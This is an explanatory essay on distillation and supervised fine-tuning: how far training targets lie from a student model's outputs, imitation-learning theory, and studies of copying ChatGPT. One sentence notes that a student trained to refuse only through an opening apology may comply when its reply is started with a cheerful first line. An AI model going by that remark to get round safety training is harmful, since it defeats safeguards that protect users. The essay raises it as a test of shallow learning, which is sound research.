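# How far training targets can sit from a model's own outputs before imitation becomes shallow

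## What makes a training target near or far

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce an answer, the model draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After this stage, the model can continue a document but often fails to do as asked. The textbook chapter *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with a similar request about gravity.

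Much of the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant consists of giving it text to copy. This text, called a training target, may come from a stronger model, a person, or the same model working under special instructions. The model being trained is the student, and whoever supplies the targets is the teacher. Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs or next-token probabilities. Sometimes the student learns the skill behind the text, but sometimes it learns only the tone, layout and usual length. One possible cause of this shallow imitation is how far the target lies from anything the student would have written unaided. Distance can mean more than one thing here, and the usual measures don't separate the meanings.

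### Copying and grading

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the basic form of imitation, trains a pretrained model on a set of example answers. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the example's token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.

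SFT pushes a target token's score up harder when the model gave that token a lower probability. The chapter *Large Language Models*, from the same textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After reading "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Each probability is computed from a raw score, the logit. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that SFT raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the target's probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the training example continues with "that", the upward push on "that" is 0.92, and the downward pushes are 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the" and 0.15 on "your". If it continues with "all", the upward push on "all" is only 0.56.

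One full-sized step on the scores would lift "that" from 0.08 to about 0.24. Real steps are far smaller, and they change the weights rather than the scores directly. The model uses the same weights in every context, so pushing hard towards an unlikely token in one answer can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. This is one way training causes forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

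During SFT, the student predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, not from its own predictions. This is called teacher forcing. Because the student trains only on contexts the teacher produced, its own early errors can compound when it generates a long answer.

Reinforcement learning reverses the roles. The student writes an answer and a reward grades it, by checking a final number, for instance, or by asking a person or another model. Answers with a good grade become more probable. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 essay from an AI company, compares the two methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning resembles playing many games with no coach, where the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end. Copying resembles watching a grandmaster, whose every move is instructive but who plays from positions a novice will seldom reach. A student that gets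 a sum wrong under reinforcement learning finds out that the answer was wrong, but not whether it mistook the order of operations or slipped in the arithmetic. SFT has a lesson for every token. (On-policy distillation, the essay's own subject, has the teacher score each token of the student's own attempt.)

The two methods have a closer mathematical relation than this contrast suggests. Suppose a target answer has four tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.5. Multiplied together these come to 0.00125, so the student would write this exact answer about once in 800 attempts. Now imagine reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the target word for word and 0 for anything else. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that SFT follows the same gradient as that scheme, provided each success counts 1/π times over, where π is the student's probability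 of writing the answer:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y|x)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer that the student samples and *y\** the target. In the example the weight is 800. The paper treats this weight as a main reason why SFT generalizes less well than reinforcement learning. The identity alone does not establish this, because the weight of 800 exactly offsets the one-in-800 chance of sampling the target, and the push on any single score never exceeds 1. The identity does show that SFT rewards only the exact target and gives no reward to a correct answer in different words.

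Reinforcement learning has the opposite limitation. It can strengthen only what the student sometimes produces, because an answer the student never gives is never graded. SFT can make a token likely even if the student had almost no chance of producing it before, which is why developers use distant targets.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

The commonest measure of how distant a text is from a model is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is the inverse of the probability that the model gives the whole text, brought back to a per-token scale by taking the *n*-th root:

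$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The four-token answer above has a perplexity equal to the fourth root of 800, or about 5.3. If its third token also had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, which corresponds to the student choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

Perplexity is an average, so it can hide very unlikely tokens. An answer in which every token has a probability of 0.19 also scores about 5.3, though no single token is very surprising. In a long answer, one unlikely token has little effect on the score, even if the whole point of the answer depends on it. A 100-token answer with every token at 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and lowering one token to 0.01 raises it only to 2.08. *Large Language Models* notes that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from two models with different tokenizers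 are hard to compare. Ranking several targets for one student avoids this problem.

Perplexity needs only the text. When the teacher is a model whose probabilities are open to inspection, one can compare the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens with the student's. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which comes in two directions. Write *T*(*v*) for the teacher's probability of token *v* and *S*(*v*) for the student's:

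$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, reverse KL over what the student would write. Both are zero when the distributions match, and otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose a teacher opens half its replies with "Yes" and half with "Certainly", while the student opens 99% with "Yes" and 1% with "Certainly". With natural logarithms:

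- forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61;
- reverse KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64.

The student has almost dropped one of the teacher's two openings. Forward KL penalises that heavily, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for "Certainly" approaches zero. Reverse KL never passes 0.69, because everything the student writes is something the teacher might have written. Swapping the two models swaps the two values. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the usual names for these tendencies. Forward KL is "mode-covering" because it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, and reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because it lets the student settle on one of the teacher's habits and leave out the rest.

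SFT on text sampled from a teacher is equivalent, on average, to minimising forward KL. Reinforcement learning is closer to minimising reverse KL. But as Piskorz and colleagues point out, the choice of KL direction is separate from the choice of which model generates the text. The text determines the partial answers at which the teacher's and student's predictions are compared, while the direction determines how to compare them. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can use either direction with text from either model.

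### Four kinds of distance

The one surprising token in the earlier four-token answer, at probability 0.01, might be the surname of an engineer who never appeared in the pretraining text, or an asterisk that opens a bold phrase where the student would have used plain type. Perplexity is 5.3 in both cases, and SFT applies the same push of 0.99. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on this ambiguity. A low probability may mark a gap that the student could usefully fill or a conflict with something it already does well, and the standard loss treats the two alike.

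The rest of the student's distribution helps explain why a target is improbable. If the student spreads its probability thinly over hundreds of surnames, it has no firm prediction, and the target supplies missing information. If it puts 0.95 on some other token, the target contradicts a firm prediction, which Wang and colleagues call a confident conflict. This evidence is only partial, because a student may be just as confident about a false date as about its preferred punctuation.

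A training target can differ from a student model's own outputs in its style, the knowledge it relies on, its method of reasoning, and how much it computes in a single step. Suppose a large model answers a mathematics question for a small student model to copy. The answer opens with a compliment and puts its steps under bold headings. It cites a theorem absent from the student's training data, argues by induction where the student would normally try small cases, and gives the product of two six-digit numbers without showing any working.

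The compliment and the headings are matters of style, since the student could have given the same content in its own way without changing the mathematics. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) formalizes this distinction for classification tasks, where several outputs can express the same label and each example uses one of them. Training then fits both the correct label and the preferred way of expressing it. In the paper's simplified model, which has one-token answers and a single linear layer, fitting this stylistic preference can move the boundary between labels and make previously correct predictions wrong, even though every training example is correct.

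In the theorem example, the target is far because it contains information the student lacks, and rewording it would not bring it closer. Supplying that information, in the target or before it, can close the gap with enough exposure.

Using induction instead of trial cases is a difference in reasoning procedure. In *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?*, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning style" to mean the phrases, order of steps, decompositions, checks and representations a model tends to use in solving problems. A model's written steps become part of the input for its next token, so a habit of checking each line can change the final answer in a way that a habit of using bold headings would not. A student model may know every fact in a solution and still be unused to working in the order the solution follows.

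Whether a student can learn to give a product without showing the working depends on its capacity, meaning what it could represent at all. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, and a small one may have no setting of its weights that multiplies six-digit numbers without intermediate steps. In that case, more examples of the same kind will not help, but a longer target with the multiplication written out might. Capacity is the hardest kind of distance to judge before training, because perplexity at that stage doesn't show whether the student could ever learn to predict a token. A loss that stays high after long training is better evidence, though poor training may also be the cause.

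### Off-policy and off-model text

Another way to sort targets is by who wrote them. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model's current way of producing outputs. On-policy data is text that the current version of the student generates during training. Off-policy data is everything else. For SFT, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) defines it as demonstrations from an external expert or some other data-generating source, rather than samples from the model being trained.

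Off-policy targets are a wide category, and some differ from the model's usual outputs almost entirely in style. Prasanna and colleagues describe one such case. They instruct a model to talk like a pirate, save its answers, and then train the same model on those answers with the instruction removed. Without it, the model would almost never open a reply with "Arr", so the targets are off-policy and many of their tokens have a low probability. But the same network produced them, using its own knowledge and capacity, and probably much of its usual way of working through a problem.

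Text from a different model, called off-model data, is a narrower class, and it can be distant in all four ways at once. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, prefer this term to "off-policy" because they sometimes have the student rewrite another model's answer in its own words. The rewrite is off-policy by the usual definition, but they want to track whether the student itself wrote the reasoning.

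| Source of the target | Off-policy? | Off-model? |
|---|---|---|
| Student, sampled afresh throughout training | No | No |
| Student, sampled once and saved before training | Increasingly, as training goes on | No |
| Student under a pirate prompt, later removed | Yes | No |
| Student, rewriting another model's answer | Yes | No, though the content is partly borrowed |
| Another model | Yes | Yes |
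| A person | Yes | No other model involved, but just as foreign |

Thinking Machines suggests that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the distribution it was drawn from, so training on the batch changes the student a little. On this account, saved samples match the student's outputs less closely as training continues, even though the student wrote them.

### When imitation is shallow

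Imitation is shallow when a model learns the form of its targets without the knowledge, skill or disposition that produced them. Training loss cannot show this, because it falls whether or not the imitation is shallow. Three tests make the idea more concrete.

One test is whether the gain carries over to tasks absent from the data. This is hard to test because large training sets contain many similar tasks. Jurafsky and Martin cite a collection of 1,600 tasks, 25 of which are versions of textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 24 of these versions and testing on the other would show little about how the model handles new kinds of task. The collection therefore groups its tasks into 76 clusters by type, so that an evaluator can withhold a whole cluster at a time.

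A separate test measures durability. The experimenter trains the finished student further on harmless data unrelated to the new behaviour, then measures the behaviour again. De la Fuente and Conmy call any weakening "wash-out". Enough further training will weaken almost any behaviour, so the result is most informative when it compares two students given the same later training. Losses of ability can also be shallow in this sense. Prasanna and colleagues call a drop in ability "shallow" if a dataset too small to have taught the ability from scratch can restore it.

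It also matters whether training changes more than the student's wording and opening tokens. One way to test this is to have a grader ignore presentation and count only correct claims. Another is to write the first few words of the reply and let the student continue. A student that has learned to refuse dangerous requests only by starting with an apology may comply when it is given a cheerful first line instead.

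A student can pass one of these tests and fail another. The habit of boxing every final answer could spread from mathematics to advice about presents and survive months of later training, but it would still be only formatting. Learning a new date improves no other task, but that doesn't make the learning shallow. A fair test of a learned fact is whether the student can recall it when the question is worded differently and use it in an argument that depends on it.

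## What theory says about copying a better model

Researchers in robotics and game playing studied imitation learning long before anyone trained chatbots. In this field, a student observes which action a teacher takes in each situation, or state, and trains to predict it. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. SFT is therefore a form of behaviour cloning, the field's simplest method. Much of the theory concerns how far the student falls behind the teacher as the task gets longer.

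### How small errors compound

Suppose a student model learns to steer from a driver who keeps to the middle of the road. The data contain almost no examples of a car with two wheels on the grass, so if the student drifts there, it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

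Let *T* be the number of steps, and let ε be the student's chance of choosing a different action from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the student's total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most *T*²ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this bound is 10, so a student that errs once in a thousand steps in the teacher's states could make ten mistakes in a hundred steps when it acts alone.

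A simple bad case gives about half that figure. Suppose that after the student's first error, every later step is also wrong. The chance of any error within 100 steps is 9.5%, and the expected number of wrong steps is 4.9. Most runs have no errors, but in those that do, about half the steps are wrong on average.

The remedy is to have the teacher correct the student in the states that the student reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

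1. Train the student on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If a student has an error rate of ε in the states its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1.

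This improvement requires a teacher that can label any state the student reaches, over a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. Mistakes must also be recoverable. A teacher that can notice a lost minus sign in a proof and correct it keeps *u* small. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, even if the teacher takes over, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

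The two bounds also measure ε on different states. A weak student may match its teacher well on the states the teacher reaches but badly on the messier ones it reaches itself. DAgger can only reduce the error to what the best available student achieves on those messier states, which may be well above 0.001.

### When the student can match its teacher

For many years the quadratic bound looked like a basic weakness of copying from a fixed dataset. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it need not apply to a student that can represent its teacher exactly and trains with the logarithmic loss, the one used in SFT. In this case, with probability at least 1 − δ,

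$$D^2(\text{student},\text{teacher}) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

*D* is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case distributions over whole answers. *D*² runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no answers in common. *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. The length *T* does not appear in the formula.

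Take a million possible students, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01. The bound on *D*² is about 0.0037, so *D* is at most 0.06. If a grader scores whole answers from 0 to 1, the student's average score is then at most 0.06 below the teacher's, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. (A real network has infinitely many possible settings, and the theory replaces the count with a measure of the network's flexibility.)

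This is consistent with the older theorem, which takes the error rate per step, ε, as given. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so a student that uses the same weights at every position can have a lower error rate per step on longer tasks. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, the chance of an error somewhere in the answer stays about the same.

The guarantee also depends on how the student is built and how its answers are scored. If the student has separate parameters for each position, practice at one doesn't help at another, and |Π| grows exponentially with *T*. The score for a whole answer must stay within a fixed range, since a penalty that accrues at every step brings back a factor of *T*. With a deterministic teacher, the bound on the student's shortfall falls in proportion to 1/*n*. With a random teacher, the general bound falls only as 1/√*n*, so halving it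 takes four times the data.

The result doesn't explain why on-policy distillation often beats SFT in practice, even when student and teacher have the same architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the teacher is noisy. In their model, the teacher takes a good action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws from a noise distribution, while the student tries to match the teacher without the noise. If the noise spoils 1% of tokens, only about one in 150 demonstrations of 500 tokens is entirely clean. They prove that once η exceeds roughly 1/*T*, where *T* is the demonstration length, the number of fixed demonstrations the student needs grows exponentially with *T*.

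If the student instead queries the same noisy teacher along its own path, the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially. This is because the student's path can stay free of the teacher's errors, and the teacher's suggestion at each point is right more often than not. The main theorem assumes that the student knows the noise rate and distribution, but a version for deterministic teachers doesn't need this assumption. Sriraman and colleagues also tested the idea on grade-school math problems. They added noise by sampling the teacher at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Their variant of on-policy distillation clearly beat offline copying when the noise was high and stayed competitive when it was low.

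### When the student cannot match its teacher

A small model usually cannot reproduce a much larger one exactly under any setting of its weights. Statisticians call this misspecification. It is the formal version of a weak student copying a strong teacher, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, name that kind of distillation as one of its sources. They ask when a training method can guarantee

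$$D^2(\text{student},\text{teacher}) \le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(\pi,\text{teacher}) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n)$$

The minimum is the squared distance from the teacher to the closest student the network could become, and more data does not reduce it. The last term is the error from having limited data, and it goes to zero as *n* grows. The approximation factor *C* limits how many times worse the trained student can be than the best possible one. When the student can match the teacher exactly, the minimum is zero, so *C* does not matter.

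For next-token training with the logarithmic loss, *C* can grow in proportion to the length of the answer. An example with two imperfect students shows why. Suppose a teacher gives one fixed answer of 1,000 tokens to each prompt:

- Student A copies it perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1. Its average loss per answer is 0.0001 × 1,000 × ln 10, or 0.23.
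- Student B gives every correct token a probability of 0.9998 on every prompt. Its average loss per answer is 1,000 × −ln 0.9998, or 0.20.

Next-token training selects student B, even though B makes at least one wrong choice in 18% of its answers and A fails on only 0.01% of prompts. A's loss counts all 1,000 tokens of its rare failure, although one wrong token would have been enough to spoil that answer. If A had given one of those tokens a probability of zero, its loss would have been infinite, and *C* can be infinite for the same reason. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the teacher's probability for a token is never more than *W* times the student's, *C* is at most on the order of *T* ln *W*, divided by the guarantee's allowed probability of failure.

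A better loss function can reduce the problem but not remove it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for every objective that adds up separate losses for each token, there are cases in which *C* grows at least in proportion to *T*, even with unlimited data. The proof also covers some methods that consult the teacher on the student's own path, so DAgger-style correction is not guaranteed to avoid the problem. However, the proof relies on an artificial case with no shared weights across positions and a best possible student whose squared distance from the teacher is 2 to the power −*T*. At 100 tokens that is about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying it by 100 would do no harm. The theorem therefore shows that the factor is unavoidable in general, but it doesn't show that the factor harms real models. The evidence of harm is stronger for the ordinary logarithmic loss, where the same growth occurs when the best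 student is at an ordinary distance from the teacher.

In principle, a student can do much better. A method that scores whole answers and tests each candidate student against every rival keeps *C* constant, whatever the length, but it needs a search that is impractical for large models. Even for a simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can make *C* nearly constant, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. At least for a two-token vocabulary, fitting blocks of *K* tokens at a time reduces the factor to about *T*/*K*, but the computation needed rises steeply with *K*. The hardness result covers students trained only on the teacher's text. It does not rule out an efficient method for students that are also given the teacher's probabilities, as in some kinds of distillation.

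Another approach is for the student to match the teacher's results without copying every choice. Many choices, such as which of two equally good steps to take first, do not affect the result. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a student that cannot represent the teacher's choices but can represent their value, meaning the total reward to expect if the teacher continues after a given action. The student can then match the teacher's results, provided that it can query the teacher along its own path. The paper also proves that no method using fixed demonstrations can guarantee this. Without further assumptions, the amount of data such a method needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the teacher's behaviour. In small simulated control tasks, the algorithm beat both DAgger and offline methods, and its lead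 was greatest when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's.

### Teachers who know more than the student

The teacher may also act on information that the student never sees. In an example from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A student learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but isn't told in advance where the prize is. In those records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

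When the student acts alone, it picks a box at random, which is the closest it can come to copying the expert. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, because the chosen box always did in training. The correct probability is one half, because the student's own choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

The Alignment Forum post *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* applies this argument to language models through a standard identity:

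$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *x* is the text and *h* is a fact only the teacher knows. Sampling from *P*(*x*) is equivalent to guessing *h* and then writing what a teacher who knew *h* would write. Suppose a teacher who knows an engineer's year of birth states it plainly in a training example. A student that has learned the form of such answers but not the fact spreads its probability over perhaps thirty possible birth years, samples one, and states it just as plainly. For the same reason, the student asks clarifying questions as rarely as the teacher did, even though it knows less and should ask more often.

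The loss rewards this confident guess, so further training on similar examples does not correct it unless they supply the missing fact. According to the post, the problem can also arise without a hidden fact. A student that is worse at mental arithmetic than its teacher will learn to use a calculator too rarely. A student that knows more than its teacher will learn to look things up needlessly. Reinforcement learning gives some incentive to correct both errors, since unwarranted confidence and unnecessary caution lose reward.

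Ortega and colleagues note that hidden information matters less when the prompt implies it. A teacher can have hidden information without having greater capacity than the student. In self-distillation, one network can serve as both, with the reference solution given only to the teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued from the student's own failed attempts. It reached the right answer 77% of the time when given the solution, 37% when given no solution, and 32% when given an unrelated one, so the gain came from the solution's content.

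Training on the student's own attempts cannot transfer all of that advantage. The paper proves that under forward KL, the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have seen, and that part of the loss cannot be removed. The student's next-token probabilities can therefore become more spread out, though any one answer drawn from them may still sound certain. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) finds that a model that solves problems well with such help can still be a bad teacher for a student without it. Its examples include the phrase "go back to the private reasoning DAG", which refers to notes that only the teacher had.

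Several remedies reduce the teacher's advantage. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes giving the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself, so that it can approve several lines of reasoning. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), which covers robotics and video games, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hid some of the task's information from the human expert, who then had to explore. Students that copied this exploration did better on new tasks. In an equivalent demonstration for a language model, the writer would look up the engineer's birth year instead of recalling it.

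### Different objectives for off-policy and on-policy distillation

Most of these results treat the student's own text as a better way to reach a fixed goal, but in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026), off-policy and on-policy distillation have different goals. The paper considers a student that minimises its average divergence from several teachers. Off-policy distillation, which the paper pairs with forward KL, leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. On-policy distillation, which it pairs with reverse KL, leads to a weighted geometric mean, calculated by raising each teacher's probability for an answer to the power of that teacher's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling them so that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1.

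The framework also covers distillation from one teacher, because the student's initial state can count as a second teacher. The formulas then describe a compromise between the new teacher's behavior and the student's initial behavior. The table applies them to an expert with a weight of 0.9 and a second teacher with a weight of 0.1. In the first two rows, the expert gives the correct answer out of ten a probability of 0.99. In the last two, the expert gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99, and the second teacher gives every token the same probability at every position.

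| Case | Off-policy target (forward KL) | On-policy target (reverse KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer; second teacher has no preference | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Correct answer; second teacher gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰ | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Correct first token of a 40-token answer | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Correct first token of a 100-token answer | 0.94 | 0.11 |

In the first row, the geometric mean almost ignores a teacher that gives every answer the same probability, whereas the average gives that teacher a weight of one tenth. Di and colleagues suggest this as one reason why on-policy distillation causes less forgetting. The second row shows a weakness of the geometric mean. If the second teacher is the student's initial state, reverse KL largely suppresses a correct answer that the student would almost never have written, while forward KL preserves most of its probability. The probability of 10⁻²⁰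 in this row is less extreme than it sounds, because an answer gets one if a model gives just twenty of its tokens a probability of 0.1 each. This suggests that on-policy distillation is safer for what the student already does well, but less suited to moving the student far from its initial state.

The last two rows depend on what follows the first token. The expert puts most of its probability on a single continuation after the correct token, but spreads it evenly across continuations after the wrong one. The geometric mean raises the relative weight of unlikely answers, many of which begin with the wrong token. Their combined weight grows with answer length until, at 68 tokens, the on-policy target gives the wrong first token more probability than the correct one.

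These calculations allow the student to adopt any distribution, so they don't account for limited capacity. They also pair each source of text with only one direction of KL, so a developer who used forward KL on the student's own text would not necessarily get the results in the on-policy column.

### Style, skill and the size of the gap

None of these theorems gives a distance at which imitation becomes shallow. In the inequality for mismatched students, the guarantee weakens steadily as the best possible student gets further from the teacher. Nobody can calculate that distance for a real network, and the theory determines *C* only up to unknown constants.

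The distance in that inequality also differs from the one that perplexity measures, because it runs from the teacher to the best model the student could become, not to the student before training. Two students with the same architecture but different pretraining have the same bound, even if the targets have low perplexity under one and high perplexity under the other. Di and colleagues account for the starting point, but only by treating it as another teacher.

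The bounds also treat style and skill alike, because Hellinger distance counts every difference between two distributions over text. Suppose a teacher gives one fixed answer to each prompt and always begins with "Certainly". A student that gives the same correct content but never uses that word is at the maximum squared distance of 2. A student that copies every word but gets the final number wrong in a tenth of its answers is at only 0.10. Style has to count because the student never observes the reward, so the guarantee must hold for every possible reward, including one given only for the word "Certainly". The value-based approach of Viano and colleagues can ignore the opening word when it doesn't affect the reward. But if graders prefer answers that begin with "Certainly", the student must learn the word along with the mathematics.

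## Copying ChatGPT, and training on unknown facts

The first big dispute about imitation in chatbots centered on what graders prefer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and kept its weights private, but anyone could collect its answers. By the spring of 2023, several groups had trained smaller, openly available models on those answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. If that was right, a cheap round of SFT could copy most of what OpenAI had built. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitators and found that these models had picked up ChatGPT's style but very little of its knowledge.

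### Raters against benchmarks

The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The training targets were ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online: about 50,000 conversations from a sharing site, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. Training runs used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this text. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

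However, Gudibande and colleagues found that as the amount of imitation data grew, the 13-billion-parameter student's scores stayed flat or fell on all three tests with definite answers. These were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

One of the paper's examples suggests how the raters could have missed this. A user asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older kind of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE adjusts a model using only the total reward from each attempt, which depends a lot on luck. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, that estimates how much reward to expect, so training can use the difference between actual and expected reward. ChatGPT's answer has an opening paragraph, a list of changes and a summary, and most of it is correct. The student's answer has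 the same layout and an equally confident tone, but it claims, among other things, that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Both answers would look expert to a crowd worker who had never heard of either method.

The style transferred quickly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second answer sampled from ChatGPT also used a list only 83% of the time, so LLaMA had almost nothing left to learn about when to use lists. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

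The students also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that often lead models to write offensive text, the students produced less toxic outputs as they trained on more imitation data, because they learned to decline much as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues treat this as a useful part of the teacher's style. An automatic toxicity score can't show how far the caution extends, such as whether a student would decline a harmful request that contains no offensive words.

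### Narrow data and larger students

Training on a much smaller dataset gave better results on factual questions. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and trained LLaMA on those alone. The scores below are exact-match percentages on Natural Questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
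|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual answers | 22 | 27 |

The larger student closed about two thirds of its gap to ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one narrow behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything. But the student probably didn't learn many new facts, because six thousand pairs can cover only a small part of what the test asks about. The pairs do show it that answers should be a few words long, which helps on a test that requires an exact match. The narrow data probably taught LLaMA to state briefly what it already knew, while the chat data may have taught it to put correct answers inside a paragraph. Format is unlikely to explain the whole fall in scores, though, because they also fell when the prompt contained three examples of the short format.

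The 2024 revision of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) adds a summarization test, scored by how many words a summary shares with a reference. The broad chat data did help on this test, raising the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 22.1 to 28.7, while 200,000 ChatGPT summaries raised it to 29.2. The prompt contains all the information needed for a summary, so a student with little stored knowledge is at less of a disadvantage. The revised paper also concludes, more mildly than the original, that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs but falls short elsewhere.

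Using a larger student improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores, but using more imitation data did not. The researchers argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a dataset a thousand times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining text could not make up the difference. The size comparison is a little imprecise because the smallest student, GPT-2, was also pretrained on older and different data. Still, the result fits the theory that more data cannot make up for a student's limited capacity.

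The experiment has other limits. Each student trained on the data only once, the prompts were whatever users had posted, and nobody tried using ChatGPT to judge the student's own answers. The original paper did not rule out that a far larger and more varied dataset would work.

### Explained answers

Within weeks, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) reported on a dataset of roughly that kind in *Orca*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 5 million answers from ChatGPT and then 1 million from GPT-4, using prompts from a large collection of academic tasks. They added instructions that asked the teacher model for explanations, such as step-by-step working or a justification for its choice. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Orca scored 49.7%, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna, a student of the same size trained on shared conversations.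 On AGIEval, which uses questions from university entrance and professional exams, Orca scored 41.7% and ChatGPT 47.2%.

These tests have definite answers, so a model can't score well just by sounding like an expert. Orca's results therefore refute the strong reading of the earlier paper, that a small student can learn only style from a much more capable teacher. They support the paper's weaker claim that broad imitation needs far more data, since Orca had about 60 times as many examples. Those examples also resembled the benchmarks more closely than casual conversations do, which may partly explain Vicuna's low score.

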